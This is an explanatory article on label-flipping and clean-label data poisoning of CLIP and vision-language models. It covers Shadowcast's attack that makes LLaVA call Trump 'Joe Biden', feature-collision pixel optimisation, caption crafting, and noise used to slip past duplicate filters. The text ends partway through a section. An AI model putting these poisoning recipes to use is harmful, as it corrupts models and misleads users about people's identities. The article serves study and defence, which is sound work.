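# Label-flipping attacks on vision-language models: how poisoned training data makes them misidentify people and things

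## What it means to flip a label in a model that answers in words

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes a picture and some text, usually a question, and writes an answer in ordinary sentences. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about them and interpret medical scans. A label-flipping attack tampers with the examples a model learns from, so that the model later gives the wrong name to ordinary pictures of a chosen person or thing.

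The usual example comes from *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which showed an open model, LLaVA-1.5, a photograph of Donald Trump and asked "Who is this person?" The normal model named Trump and mentioned his suit and tie. A second copy, trained on data that included a hundred doctored examples, answered "This person is the current U.S. president Joe Biden" and also mentioned the suit and tie. The photograph had not been altered, and any user might ask the same question. Someone who knew neither man's face would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

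### The parts of the model, and where an attacker can get at them

Most vision-language models have the same basic layout, which Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*. A vision encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, called its features. These numbers act as coordinates in a "feature space", where pictures that the encoder treats as similar lie close together. Two photographs of Trump at different rallies should be closer to each other than to a photograph of Biden. A connector, usually a much smaller network, then converts the features into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model processes the converted features together with the user's question and writes the reply. Several of the attacks depend on the fact that the language model never receives the pixels, so all its information about the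 face in the picture comes through the features.

Developers train these parts in stages, and researchers have attacked three of them.

Contrastive training produces the vision encoder. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs (*CleanCLIP*, 2023) and released in 2021. An image encoder and a text encoder learn together to place pictures and captions in a shared space. In a batch of N pairs, training pulls each picture towards its own caption and pushes apart the N² − N mismatched combinations (Yang, He and colleagues, *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, 2022). The pairs come from the web, and no human reviews them before training (Carlini and Terzis, *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, 2021). CLIP can only measure how well a given text fits a given picture, but its image encoder is a common starting point for models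 that write.

Instruction tuning comes after the parts are joined. Developers show the model a picture, a request and a good answer, and adjust it to make that answer more probable. They typically freeze the vision encoder and train only the connector, the language model or both. The datasets are far smaller than a web scrape and usually of better quality. Xu and colleagues, for example, tuned their model on 3,500 detailed image descriptions. In a set that small, a few dozen bad examples make up a noticeable share, but they are also easier for a careful person to find.

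Preference tuning, a later polishing step, uses pairs of answers. Each example holds a picture, a question, an answer that an annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected. The common method is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which developers have used to make vision-language models invent fewer details. It compares the model with a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it stood before this stage. Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, write the quantity that training pushes up as

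m = log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)],

where π is the probability that the current model gives to an answer and π_ref the probability from the reference copy. The loss is −log σ(βm), with σ the S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β a scaling constant. So the model improves its score by making the chosen answer likelier than it used to be, the rejected one less likely, or some of each.

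### Flipping labels in a classifier

The phrase "label flipping" is older than vision-language models and was first used literally, for attacks on classifiers. A classifier learns from a table in which each row holds an item and its correct class, such as an e-mail and whether it is spam. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker can change only the class column. *BadLabel* (2023) traces the idea to 2010 work on spam filters, in which the attacker marks legitimate messages as spam. A filter trained on those labels may then block legitimate mail.

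Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, studied label-flipping attacks on the support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time that draws a boundary between two classes of data points. A year later Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, worked out which labels an attacker should flip. Each label y is either +1 or −1. A variable z equals 1 if the attacker flips the label and 0 otherwise, so the label in the tampered set is y(1 − 2z). Each flip has a weight, and the total weight of the flips must stay within a fixed limit.

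Choosing which labels to flip is hard because the victim responds to any set of flips by training the best classifier it can on the tampered data. The attacker wants that classifier to do as badly as possible on new data. Trying every combination is impractical, since there are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and the researchers stopped their exhaustive search after a month. Instead, they looked for flipped labels that fit poorly with a classifier trained on the clean data but fit well with one trained on the tampered data.

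On one synthetic dataset of 100 points, flipping 20 labels chosen by the attack raised the error of the more flexible type of support vector machine from 3.2% to 32.4%, while flipping 20 at random hardly changed it. With 200 training examples from each of ten real datasets, the attack made this type of classifier no better than chance on five of them by flipping fewer than 10% of the labels. On the most fragile dataset, 2.2% was enough, compared with 6.6% for random flips. Which labels the attacker flips clearly matters as much as how many, at least for this kind of classifier.

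*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a collaborative spam filter. The filter learns from its users' "spam" and "not spam" clicks, so an attacker needs only an account to flip labels.

A better-known paper by the same group, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), describes a slightly different attack, which inserts a new training point. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov copied an example from one class, gave it the label of the other, and then gradually altered the example to do more damage. In a test on handwritten digits, a single such point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, and most of the increase came from altering the image rather than from flipping the label. Later attackers found that they didn't need the wrong label at all.

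### A model without a label column

Label flipping in a classifier doesn't carry over directly to a model that writes sentences, because a vision-language model's training data has no column of classes to edit and no fixed list of possible answers. The equivalent of a label depends on the training stage. In contrastive training, it is the caption. In instruction tuning, it is the target answer, which may be a full paragraph in which the name "Joe Biden" appears once. In preference tuning, the closest equivalent is the mark that shows which of two answers is better.

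An attacker can still flip labels at each stage of training. He can add a photograph of Trump to a web dataset with a caption about Biden, or to an instruction set with an answer that names Biden. In preference data, he can mark "Joe Biden" as the chosen answer for a picture of Trump and "Donald Trump" as the rejected one. Jian and Yang ran that swap as a comparison for their own method, and it is probably the closest modern equivalent of the spam-filter attack.

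The attacker's aim has changed, though. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert wanted a two-class classifier to fail as often as possible, on any input. Each input had only one possible wrong answer, so the attacker did not need to choose one. An attacker who makes a model call Trump "Joe Biden" wants that particular mistake and would like everything else to keep working, since a model that performed badly overall would attract attention. Surveys do not yet fully reflect this change. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still defines label flipping by its damage to overall performance. It puts the Trump–Biden attack in a separate category, for attacks that align the features of one concept with those of another.

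### Wrong labels, and right labels that produce wrong answers

In this literature, "label flipping" refers to two kinds of attack. One puts false text in the training data. In the other, all the training text is true, and only the finished model's answer is flipped.

A poison sample is any training example that an attacker has inserted or altered, and researchers call it dirty-label if its caption is false. A photograph of Trump with the caption "Joe Biden at a podium" is dirty-label. Making such a sample takes no technical skill. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) mentions another practical advantage of label flipping in general, which is that the data items themselves are untouched and so show no odd artefacts. But anyone who looks at the picture and the caption together can see the mistake.

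Clean-label poison passes that inspection because the reviewer sees an image that matches its caption. The sample is a photograph of Biden with a truthful caption about him, and the attacker has changed the pixels very slightly. Both Xu and colleagues and Jian and Yang allowed a change of at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

An attacker can teach a model to call Trump "Biden" without adding any falsely named picture of Trump to the training set. The method, called feature collision, comes from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), a paper on image classifiers. The attacker searches for small pixel changes that give a photograph of Biden nearly the same features as a photograph of Trump, while people still see Biden. The text paired with the altered photograph correctly names Biden, so training ties his name to Trump's features. When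 a user later uploads an ordinary picture of Trump, its features are close to those of the altered photograph, and the model calls him Biden.

The two kinds of attack are more alike than they look. The language model works from features, so a pair that combines Trump-like features with the word "Biden" is in effect mislabelled, even though the label looks correct to a human viewer. This explains feature collision well, but not every clean-label attack. Jian and Yang choose their pixel changes by the direction in which a sample pushes the model during training, and the altered picture need not resemble Trump in feature space.

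Papers use different terms for the two concepts in an attack. Xu and colleagues call Trump the "original concept", the person or class whose pictures the model is meant to misidentify, and Biden the "destination concept", the wrong name that the attacker wants. Jian and Yang follow *Poison Frogs* in calling Trump the "target" and Biden the "base". Carlini and Terzis use "target" for both the image under attack and the label it is meant to receive. The terms "original" and "destination" are much harder to mix up.

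### Doctored photographs and hidden triggers

Two other attacks can produce the same wrong answer on screen, and news reports and even technical papers sometimes run them together with poisoning.

In a test-time attack, the model is sound and the attacker alters the input picture. For example, he adjusts the pixels of a photograph of Trump until the model answers "Joe Biden", then submits it. The next person to upload an unaltered photograph still gets the right answer. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the model through its training data. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) assumes that the attacker tampers with this data and leaves the test data alone. The model itself is then faulty, which affects everyone who asks it about Trump. Xu and colleagues give this wider effect as their main reason for taking poisoning more seriously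 than attacks that need a specially prepared prompt.

Clean-label poisoning can be confused with a test-time attack because both involve doctored photographs, and the same optimisation method (projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges pixels while keeping the total change within a limit) can produce both. They differ in when the doctored picture is used and whom it shows. A test-time attacker doctors a picture of Trump and shows it to a finished model, whereas a feature-collision attacker doctors pictures of Biden and leaves them where a developer will collect them for training.

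A trigger backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the model gives the wrong answer only when a particular mark or phrase appears in the input. Carlini and Terzis used a small checkerboard patch on the image as the trigger. A model with this kind of backdoor would identify Trump correctly in every normal photograph and output "Joe Biden" only when the patch was present. A triggerless attack would make the model misidentify him in normal photographs.

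Each design has a drawback for the attacker. A backdoor works only if someone adds the mark to the picture given to the model, so it does not affect most photographs that the public uploads. A triggerless attack needs nothing further after training, but a developer who happens to test the model on a few pictures of Trump will notice it at once, while the same test would not reveal a backdoor.

Attacks with a trigger and attacks without one can each use either true captions (clean labels) or false ones. *CleanCLIP* includes trigger attacks that leave the marked image's caption unchanged, and some of the triggers in its experiments are invisible. The Trump–Biden answer at the start of this section came from an attack with true captions and no trigger.

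### Dose and effect

Most of these experiments are described partly by their poison rate, the number of poison samples divided by the number of clean ones. Fifty doctored Biden pictures added to 3,500 clean examples give a rate of about 1.4%. Yang and colleagues divide by the whole training set, poison included, which makes almost no difference at such low rates. The same rate means more poison files in a larger dataset, so a tiny percentage doesn't always mean a tiny number of files. Carlini and Terzis tested three poison pairs in a web dataset of three million, a rate of 0.0001%.

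The attack success rate is the share of pictures of the original concept, none of them used in the attack, for which the model gives the attacker's answer. If the model answers "Joe Biden" for 190 of 200 such photographs of Trump, the rate is 95%, though authors differ on what exactly counts as giving that answer. This rate covers only pictures of Trump, so Jian and Yang also report clean accuracy, the share of Biden photographs that the model still identifies correctly. A model that called everybody Joe Biden would score 100% on both measures. Jian and Yang test the model's broader abilities separately on VizWiz and GQA, two standard collections of questions about pictures.

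## Wrong captions in CLIP: first one photograph, then a whole class

The first label-flipping experiments on models that learn from pictures and text together used CLIP. Researchers poisoned the training data with pictures whose captions described something else. They published the experiments in 2021 and 2022, before chatbots that accept photographs reached the general public. CLIP only scores how well a sentence fits a picture, but those scores can be used to match a name to a face, and an attacker can make CLIP favor the wrong name.

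### How CLIP learns and how it names things

CLIP's training pulls each of the N pictures in a batch towards its own caption and away from the others. Closeness here usually means cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of features point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, write the quantity that training reduces as

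L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(s(i,i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j)/τ) ],

where s(i,j) is the similarity between picture i and caption j, and τ, the "temperature", sets how much small differences in similarity count. The fraction in the brackets approaches 1 when a picture fits its own caption much better than it fits the other captions in the batch. CLIP's full formula adds a mirror-image term that compares each caption with all the pictures.

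Suppose, for illustration, that a batch holds two pairs and τ is 0.1. A photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.3 with the caption "a brown dog on a beach" and 0.1 with "a toy basketball". If the photograph is paired with the dog caption, the fraction is e³/(e³ + e¹), or 0.88, and the photograph adds 0.13 to the sum. If an attacker has paired it with the basketball caption, the fraction drops to 0.12 and the photograph adds 2.13. The pull on a pair is proportional to how far its fraction falls short of 1, so the pull on the false pair is about seven times as strong as it would be on the true one. This is one reason why a few false captions can still affect a model trained on millions of true ones.

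To have CLIP name what is in a picture, a user writes one caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a basketball". CLIP computes how similar each caption is to the picture and chooses the one with the highest score. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model needs no further training on the possible answers. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, OpenAI's researchers also used this method to identify people. They gave the model 100 celebrities' names to choose from for each photograph, and it picked the right one 59.2% of the time.

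So a caption serves as a label. If training has pulled the dog photograph towards captions about basketballs, "a photo of a basketball" may well get the highest score when someone later asks what the photograph shows.

A spam filter's class labels are fixed, so it can fit a false label only by changing how it treats the item. CLIP can also change the caption's features. Carlini and Terzis point out that training can fit a false pair, such as a photograph of a dog captioned "basketball", by moving the picture's features towards those of the word, the word's features towards those of the picture, or both. They wanted to corrupt the image encoder, which developers often reuse without the text encoder, so they gave the same picture many different captions about basketballs. Training can shift the features of one picture more easily than those of dozens of varied sentences.

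### One photograph among three million

In the triggerless attack from their paper, the attacker chooses one photograph and one wrong class. He collects captions about that class, then adds the photograph to the training data once with each caption. He can find the captions by searching existing data for the name of the class. A search for "basketball" also turned up "basketball hoop with no net on side of rural home", which describes something else, but most of the results were good enough and the attack still worked. An attacker who knows more about CLIP can use OpenAI's list of 80 standard wordings, such as "a photo of a basketball".

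Developers of large datasets often delete duplicates, which might catch a photograph that appears dozens of times. Carlini and Terzis found that adding faint random noise to each copy or changing a few words in the captions got past a filter for exact duplicates without weakening the attack.

The researchers trained CLIP models from scratch on Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3 million captioned web pictures, and on a 15-million-picture subset of another such collection, YFCC. For each test, they picked a random photograph from the Conceptual Captions pictures set aside for checking models, and a random wrong class from the 1,000 in ImageNet, a standard image collection. They then added between 1 and 512 poison samples. Each training run took about 100 hours of GPU time on the smaller dataset and 600 on the larger.

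With three poison samples among 3 million pairs, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. Carlini and Terzis measured this by training 32 models and counting the share that gave the chosen photograph the chosen class. With only 32 models, this is a rough estimate of how often an attack on a single photograph would work, and it could easily have been 30% or 50%.

Fifteen poison samples among YFCC's 15 million pairs, the same rate, worked 20% of the time. The attacker needed five times as many samples as on the smaller dataset for half the success, so Carlini and Terzis were generous in concluding that the larger dataset was not much harder to poison. Still, preparing fifteen pictures takes little work, and 20% is far above the 0.1% expected from a random guess among 1,000 classes.

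None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary zero-shot tests, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have seen nothing wrong.

Carlini and Terzis ran another test that matters more for models that answer in words. They discarded the text encoder and trained a simple classifier on the image encoder's features for 50,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures. The photograph fooled this classifier in exactly the cases where it had fooled CLIP. The error must therefore have been in the picture's features, and any new system built on that encoder would have inherited it. Carlini and Terzis did not connect a poisoned encoder to a language model, and they noted in 2021 that, to their knowledge, nobody yet used models like CLIP where security was critical.

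Their paper also includes a trigger backdoor, whose numbers are easy to confuse with these. They put a 16-by-16-pixel checkerboard patch on many different pictures and gave them captions about one class. With about 300 such samples in 3 million, or 0.01%, the attack worked half the time on any picture with the patch. Two unrelated pictures with the patch had a similarity of 0.78, whereas ordinary pairs usually scored about 0.1.

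### Why the error stayed with one picture

The test of the triggerless attack used the same photograph that the attacker had planted in the training data. If that had been a press photograph of Trump with captions about Biden, the attack would have aimed to change the name for that photograph only, which is a much smaller achievement than making a model confuse the two men in general.

Memorisation probably explains this. Wang and colleagues measured it by training two CLIP models on the same data, except that only one model's data included a certain set of picture-caption pairs. A pair has been memorised if its picture and caption fit together much better in the model trained on it. Their memorisation score also accounts for how well the picture and caption fit unrelated material. The researchers then shuffled the captions of 500 out of 5,000 such pairs, so that each of the 500 pictures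 had a caption from a different one.

The pairs with wrong captions got an average memorisation score of 0.586. The correct pairs scored 0.440, almost the same as the 0.438 they had scored in a model trained without shuffled captions. CLIP had memorised the false pairs as individual exceptions, and what it had learned from the true ones hardly changed. This fits what Carlini and Terzis saw in a model that gave a wrong answer for one photograph but kept its normal accuracy elsewhere, although Wang and colleagues were not testing an attack and their shuffled captions had no common purpose.

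The choice of photograph also helped the attacker. It came from pictures set aside for checking, so the training data presumably held no correctly captioned copy that would move its features toward the right label. An attack on a whole class has to overcome thousands of correct captions.

The one-photograph attack is still a standard test. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025), which proposes a defence, assumes an attacker who targets one picture and finds the captions in one of the same two ways.

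### From one photograph to a class

A year after Carlini and Terzis, Yang and colleagues tried to extend the error to pictures the model had never seen. They worked with image search, where a user types a description and the system returns the pictures whose features are closest to those of the description. One of their attacks made descriptions of sheep return pictures of aeroplanes.

For this, the poison paired aeroplane pictures with captions about sheep. If the picture is the starting point, aeroplanes are the original concept, because their images have the wrong captions, and sheep are the destination concept. Yang and colleagues use the terms the other way round because their attack starts from the text.

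They pursued three goals of increasing difficulty:

- Single image: any description of a sheep should bring up one particular aeroplane photograph, which is in the poison.
- Class to class: any description of a sheep should bring up aeroplane photographs in general, including ones that are new to the model.
- Several classes at once: the same batch of poison should also link a second pair, such as sofas and birds.

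All three attacks were tested with descriptions that were new to the model. The class-to-class attack was also tested on new pictures, so it comes closest to making the model misidentify a person in every photograph.

Search results come as a ranked list, so Yang and colleagues scored the attacks with two measures of position. Hit@K is the share of queries for which at least one of the attacker's pictures appears in the first K results. MinRank is the position of the first such picture. A successful attack has a high Hit@K and a low MinRank. Suppose four people search for sheep, and the first aeroplane appears at positions 1, 3, 8 and 40. Hit@1 is 25%, Hit@5 is 50%, Hit@10 is 75%, and the average MinRank is 13.

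Yang and colleagues took OpenAI's already trained CLIP and trained it for ten more rounds, a common practice that takes less computation than training from scratch. They used two datasets of captioned photographs. The first, Flickr-PASCAL, combined Flickr30k with half of PASCAL, and they tested on the other half of PASCAL, 500 pictures in 20 classes. The second was COCO, with 3,900 test pictures in 78 classes. For the single-image and class-to-class attacks, they added 125 poison pairs to Flickr-PASCAL, a rate of 0.08%, and 1,420 to COCO, about 0.24%.

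| Query and the attacker's pictures | Dataset | Hit@10, clean | Hit@10, poisoned | Average MinRank, clean | Average MinRank, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep, one aeroplane photograph | Flickr-PASCAL | 3% | 97% | 79 | 2.2 |
| Boat, one dog photograph | COCO | 4% | 78% | 154 | 12.7 |
| Sheep, any aeroplane | Flickr-PASCAL | 20% | 94% | 51 | 2.2 |
| Boat, any dog | COCO | 12% | 52% | 123 | 15.3 |

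On Flickr-PASCAL, the class-to-class attack did nearly as well as the one that promoted a single photograph, so the error had spread to new pictures. The class-to-class attack was weaker on COCO, even though the poison rate there was three times as high. When a second pair of classes was added to the same poison, sheep queries still brought up an aeroplane in the first ten results 98% of the time, but sofa queries brought up a bird only 55% of the time.

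These figures slightly overstate the effect of the attack, which mostly inserted wrong pictures among the right ones. A search for sheep counts as a hit at ten even if only one of the ten pictures is an aeroplane and the other nine are sheep. An aeroplane came first in only 28% of the Flickr-PASCAL searches, and on COCO a dog came first for about 1% of boat queries, slightly less often than before the poisoning. Ordinary searches worked about as well as they did in the clean model. On Flickr-PASCAL, the correct picture appeared in the first ten results 96.8% of the time, compared with 97.1% in the clean model.

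Yang and colleagues also didn't report how the poisoned model would label a photo of an aeroplane. This can't be inferred from the search results, because the photo's features may now be close to "a photo of a sheep" but even closer to "a photo of an aeroplane". A search for sheep would then wrongly return the aeroplane, but the model would still label it correctly.

### What makes the error spread

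Carlini and Terzis paired one picture with many false captions, so the model could fit all the pairs by making an exception for that picture. Yang and colleagues paired many aeroplane pictures with many sheep captions. A model could still memorise each of these pairs separately, but it could also fit them all by learning a general association between how aeroplanes look and the wording of sheep captions, which would also apply to new aeroplane pictures.

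The best evidence for this comes from a test in which they planted the poison in a different dataset, Visual Genome. They had no class labels there, so they found suitable material by searching the captions for words such as "lamb", "goat" and "jet". The model trained on that data made the same error on PASCAL's aeroplanes, with an aeroplane in the first five results for 88% of sheep queries, which could not have happened if it had only memorised certain photographs.

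Correctly captioned examples of a class also weaken a class-wide attack. Yang and colleagues tried every pairing of PASCAL's 20 classes, and in most cases the first wrong picture appeared, on average, at around position ten. The attack was noticeably weaker when the wrong pictures were meant to be of people. They suggest this is because people also appear in many pictures labelled as something else. A picture classed as "chair", for example, may show several people sitting together and have a caption that mentions only them. The dataset therefore contains many more correctly captioned pictures of people than its labels indicate, and these dilute the poisoned examples.

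People may still be at risk of misidentification. "Person" is about the most common thing in any photograph collection, but a particular politician appears in a tiny share of the pictures, so a named individual should be easier to attack than people in general. Yang and colleagues tested no named individuals.

The choice of the two classes matters too. Sheep and aeroplanes have little in common, and Yang and colleagues chose the pictures for their poison at random. *MP-Nav* (2025) improved on their attack by choosing pairs of concepts with similar meanings and then selecting the most suitable examples. An attacker with a fixed aim can't always choose a similar pair, but two elderly politicians in dark suits are already fairly similar, which helps an attacker who wants a model to confuse them.

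It is less clear which encoder learns the error. Yang and colleagues repeated the class-to-class attack on Flickr-PASCAL with one encoder frozen, so that training changed only the other. Hit@10 was 92.0% with the text encoder frozen and 91.2% with the image encoder frozen, so poisoning either encoder alone was enough to produce nearly the full effect. When both could change, the image encoder appeared to change more in the main comparison, but the text encoder appeared to change more in a set of five repeated runs.

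Which encoder contains the error matters a lot for a model like LLaVA, which reuses CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder, so an error in the text encoder would not carry over. It makes no difference for image search, which uses both. The evidence about where the error lies is better for the single-photograph attack than for the class-wide one, because Carlini and Terzis checked the image encoder separately.

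### Better captions

For several years, attackers put little effort into captions and used any that mentioned the right word. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) showed how much more effective attacks could be with better captions. It returned to the single-photograph attack and identified two problems with borrowed captions. There are often too few of them. In a collection of a million captions, more than half of ImageNet's classes had fewer than 30 that an attacker could use. Captions also describe whole scenes, including details unrelated to the class. In the basketball caption from earlier, "rural home" pulls the photograph towards houses and countryside.

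Their method begins by ranking the captions that already exist. For each one, a program deletes a few words at a time, in every combination, to find the part that describes the background. It keeps the remainder with the highest value of

similarity(remainder, picture) − similarity(remainder, class),

where "picture" is the photograph that the caption originally described. This remainder fits the scene but says as little as possible about the class. The program then puts the captions in order of how close their backgrounds come to the class. A caption about a point guard attempting a dunk should do well, since it suggests basketball even without the word.

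A second program writes new captions. It mixes the features of a good caption with a small amount of its picture's features, turns the mixture back into text, and discards results that share too many words with existing captions. The attacker can then repeat the process with the enlarged collection. He needs no access to the model under attack, because a publicly available CLIP model supplies all the features.

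Yao and colleagues tested this on models they trained from scratch on a million pairs. They picked 24 photographs, gave each a random wrong class and wrote 35 captions for each. On Conceptual Captions, ordinary borrowed captions succeeded for 15 of the 24 photographs (62.5%), and the new captions succeeded for 23 (95.8%). On YFCC, the rate rose from 66.7% to 91.7%. The samples are small, but the improvement is large and appears on both datasets.

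Poisoning lowered the model's general accuracy slightly on Conceptual Captions, from 33.4% to 32.2%. On YFCC, accuracy fell from 11.0% to 9.0%, a loss of nearly a fifth from an already poor score.

The attack succeeded for 75% of the photographs when the caption-writing program used a standard method that tends to produce near-copies. Discarding the near-copies, with no other change, raised this to 91.7%. This supports what Carlini and Terzis had argued about varied captions. Varied wording apparently makes it harder for training to absorb the poison in the text encoder, although Yao and colleagues did not measure the two encoders separately.

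They also combined their captions with altered pictures. The captions modestly raised the success rate of MetaPoison, an earlier method that changes the pixels of training images, from 27.5% to 35.2%. The captions alone had done far better than this combination, though the attacks differ too much for a strict comparison. For a backdoor with a visible patch, captions raised Hit@1 from 79.3% to 85.7%. The paper's highest Hit@1, 98.7%, came from a different attack, in which the user's search text must contain a trigger phrase.

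### A mismatch that anyone can see

All the triggerless attacks on CLIP described so far are dirty-label, except perhaps where Yao and colleagues added altered pictures. Anyone who saw an aeroplane with the caption "two lambs graze on grass" would notice the mismatch. The captions from *ToxicTextCLIP* were more fluent than ordinary web captions by a standard measure of how predictable a text is, so proofreading the text alone would not expose them. But anyone who also looked at the pictures could still see that a caption about basketball was wrong for a picture of a dog.

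Nobody checks a web scrape of millions of image-caption pairs by hand, but software can. Yang and colleagues found that a simple filter for mismatched captions stopped their own class-to-class attack. Instruction-tuning datasets are much smaller, so a developer could even read a good part of the examples. Later attackers therefore turned to clean-label poison, which uses plausible-looking pairs. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) treats such pairs as a central difficulty in cleaning a training set.

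## Trump named as Biden after fifty matching image-text pairs

Xu and colleagues designed their attack, Shadowcast, to get past a developer who reads the training data. Each clean-label pair combines an altered photograph of Joe Biden with a truthful caption. About fifty of these pairs, mixed with 3,500 ordinary ones, were enough to make LLaVA-1.5 call Donald Trump "Joe Biden" in more than 95% of new photographs of him.

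The researchers presented the work in 2024 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. They described it as the first poisoning attack to make a vision-language model give the attacker's answer to everyday questions about ordinary pictures. It changed the sentences that a user reads, whereas the earlier attacks on CLIP had corrupted similarity scores and search results.

### What the attacker can do

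The attacker can find pictures of Trump and Biden and add some image-text pairs to the data a developer uses to fine-tune a model. He can't influence the training procedure, change the finished model or alter the pictures that users later upload.

The attacker's poison must also be clean-label, which makes the attack harder to prepare. Carlini and Terzis needed only a photograph and some borrowed captions. An attacker who hides the poison in the pixels needs a vision encoder to work with, because he has to know how it will convert those pixels into features. In the main experiments, he has a copy of the victim model's encoder but not its connector or language model, a setting Xu and colleagues call "grey-box". This is realistic for open models, whose encoders anyone can download, but much less so for closed ones. For closed models, the researchers tested a "black-box" attacker, who makes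 the poison with a different open model and hopes that it still works.

The researchers wrote a program that searched Google's image search for Trump's and Biden's names and collected more than 500 Creative Commons pictures of each man. They removed the poor and irrelevant ones by hand, kept about 200 of each for making poison and set aside another 200 for testing.

### A caption that has to name Biden

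Training on an image-text pair makes the model more likely to produce the words of the text when it sees similar features. Suppose an altered photograph of Biden has features like Trump's, and the caption reads "a man in a suit gives a speech at a podium". The model then learns to connect Trump's features with a man in a suit at a podium, which is often true of Trump as well. The poison does damage only through words that are true of Biden and false of Trump, most importantly Biden's name.

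Automatic captions often leave the name out, so Shadowcast produces its text in two steps. First, LLaVA-1.5 describes the photograph in detail, which keeps the caption close to what the picture shows. Then GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, rewrites the description with an instruction to mention "Joe Biden". For the other label-flipping task, the instruction was to mention "low fuel light".

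One of the resulting captions describes Biden in a suit and tie, giving a speech from a podium. Another, for a picture of him in a military uniform with a sword, compares his looks to Napoleon's. This caption is odd but fits the picture, so a reviewer comparing the two would have no reason to reject it.

The poisoned model may have learned a stock phrase from the captions along with the name Biden, although two published examples are too few to be sure. It described two different photographs of Trump with the same sentence, about the "current U.S. president Joe Biden" in a suit and tie. The clean model had described the two photographs differently, and for one of them it had called Trump the 45th president.

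### A picture that people and the encoder see differently

The attacker pairs each Biden photograph with a randomly chosen photograph of Trump. He then looks for an altered version of the Biden photograph that solves

minimise ‖F(p) − F(t)‖₂ over p, subject to ‖p − b‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

Here b is the original Biden photograph, t is the Trump photograph, p is the altered picture and F is the vision encoder. The first expression is the straight-line distance between the features of the altered picture and those of the Trump photograph. The second is the largest change to any single colour value, and 8/255 means 8 brightness steps.

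The search starts from the Biden photograph. At each step, a program works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel value would bring the photograph's features closer to Trump's, then moves the value 0.2 brightness levels in that direction. If a value's total change exceeds the limit, the program cuts it back to the limit. The program halves the size of the moves after 1,000 steps and stops after 2,000. A value that always moved in the same direction would reach the limit in 40 steps, so the program spends most of its time finding a better combination of small changes.

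Each picture took an average of 86 seconds on an Nvidia A4000, a workstation graphics card, so fifty would take about 72 minutes.

Such a picture can exist because thousands of tiny pixel changes that a person would overlook can add up to a large change in an encoder's features when they all push in the same direction.

### The attack in two dimensions

Suppose an encoder represented every picture with two numbers, its features. An ordinary photograph of Biden has the features (0, 1), and one of Trump has (1, 0). The attacker alters a Biden photograph until its features are (0.9, 0.1), which is 0.14 away from the Trump photograph and 1.27 away from the ordinary Biden photograph.

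Suppose also that the rest of the model picks a name by computing a score, the second number minus the first. A positive score means "Biden" and a negative one means "Trump". The clean model names both ordinary photographs correctly, with a score of 1 for Biden's and −1 for Trump's. The altered photograph scores −0.8, so the clean model would call it Trump.

The caption labels the altered photograph as Biden, so training has to correct the score towards "Biden". It can do so only by changing the score's two weights, which start at −1 and 1. In a simple model like this one, the correction adds a multiple of the picture's features to the weights. Adding 1.5 × (0.9, 0.1) gives new weights of 0.35 and 1.15. The table compares this with the same correction for an unaltered Biden photograph, which adds 1.5 × (0, 1).

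| Picture | Features | Score before training | Score after training on the altered photograph | Score after training on an unaltered Biden photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Altered Biden | (0.9, 0.1) | −0.8 | 0.43 | −0.65 |
| Trump | (1, 0) | −1 | 0.35 | −1 |

After training on the altered photograph, the model names that photograph correctly. It also calls Trump "Biden", because his features are almost the same as those of the altered photograph and training did not teach it to distinguish them. It still identifies Biden correctly. The unaltered photograph does not affect Trump's score, because the two men's features have nothing in common in this example.

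Training on a correctly named photograph of Trump would lower the first weight again. The 3,500 clean examples were general picture descriptions and presumably included few or no such photographs.

A real encoder produces far more than two numbers, and a language model chooses between many thousands of words. The example also leaves out everything the two men have in common, such as suits and podiums. But it shows why the attack needs no false label. To the developer, training appears only to have taught the model to recognise a difficult picture of Biden.

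*Poison Frogs*, which introduced feature collision, similarly compares the technique to adversarial training, a defence in which developers train a model on doctored pictures with correct labels so that such pictures no longer fool it. Poisoning by feature collision works in the same way and produces the attacker's error as a side effect.

### Why a frozen encoder helps

Shadowcast's objective comes almost unchanged from that paper. Its authors, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, first minimised

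‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖²,

where f gives the features in the last layer but one of a classifier, and β sets how heavily the search penalises visible changes. In an appendix, they replaced the penalty with a fixed limit of 2 brightness steps per value. Apart from the larger limit and the use of a vision encoder, this is the formula in Shadowcast. Squaring the distance makes no difference to which picture comes out best.

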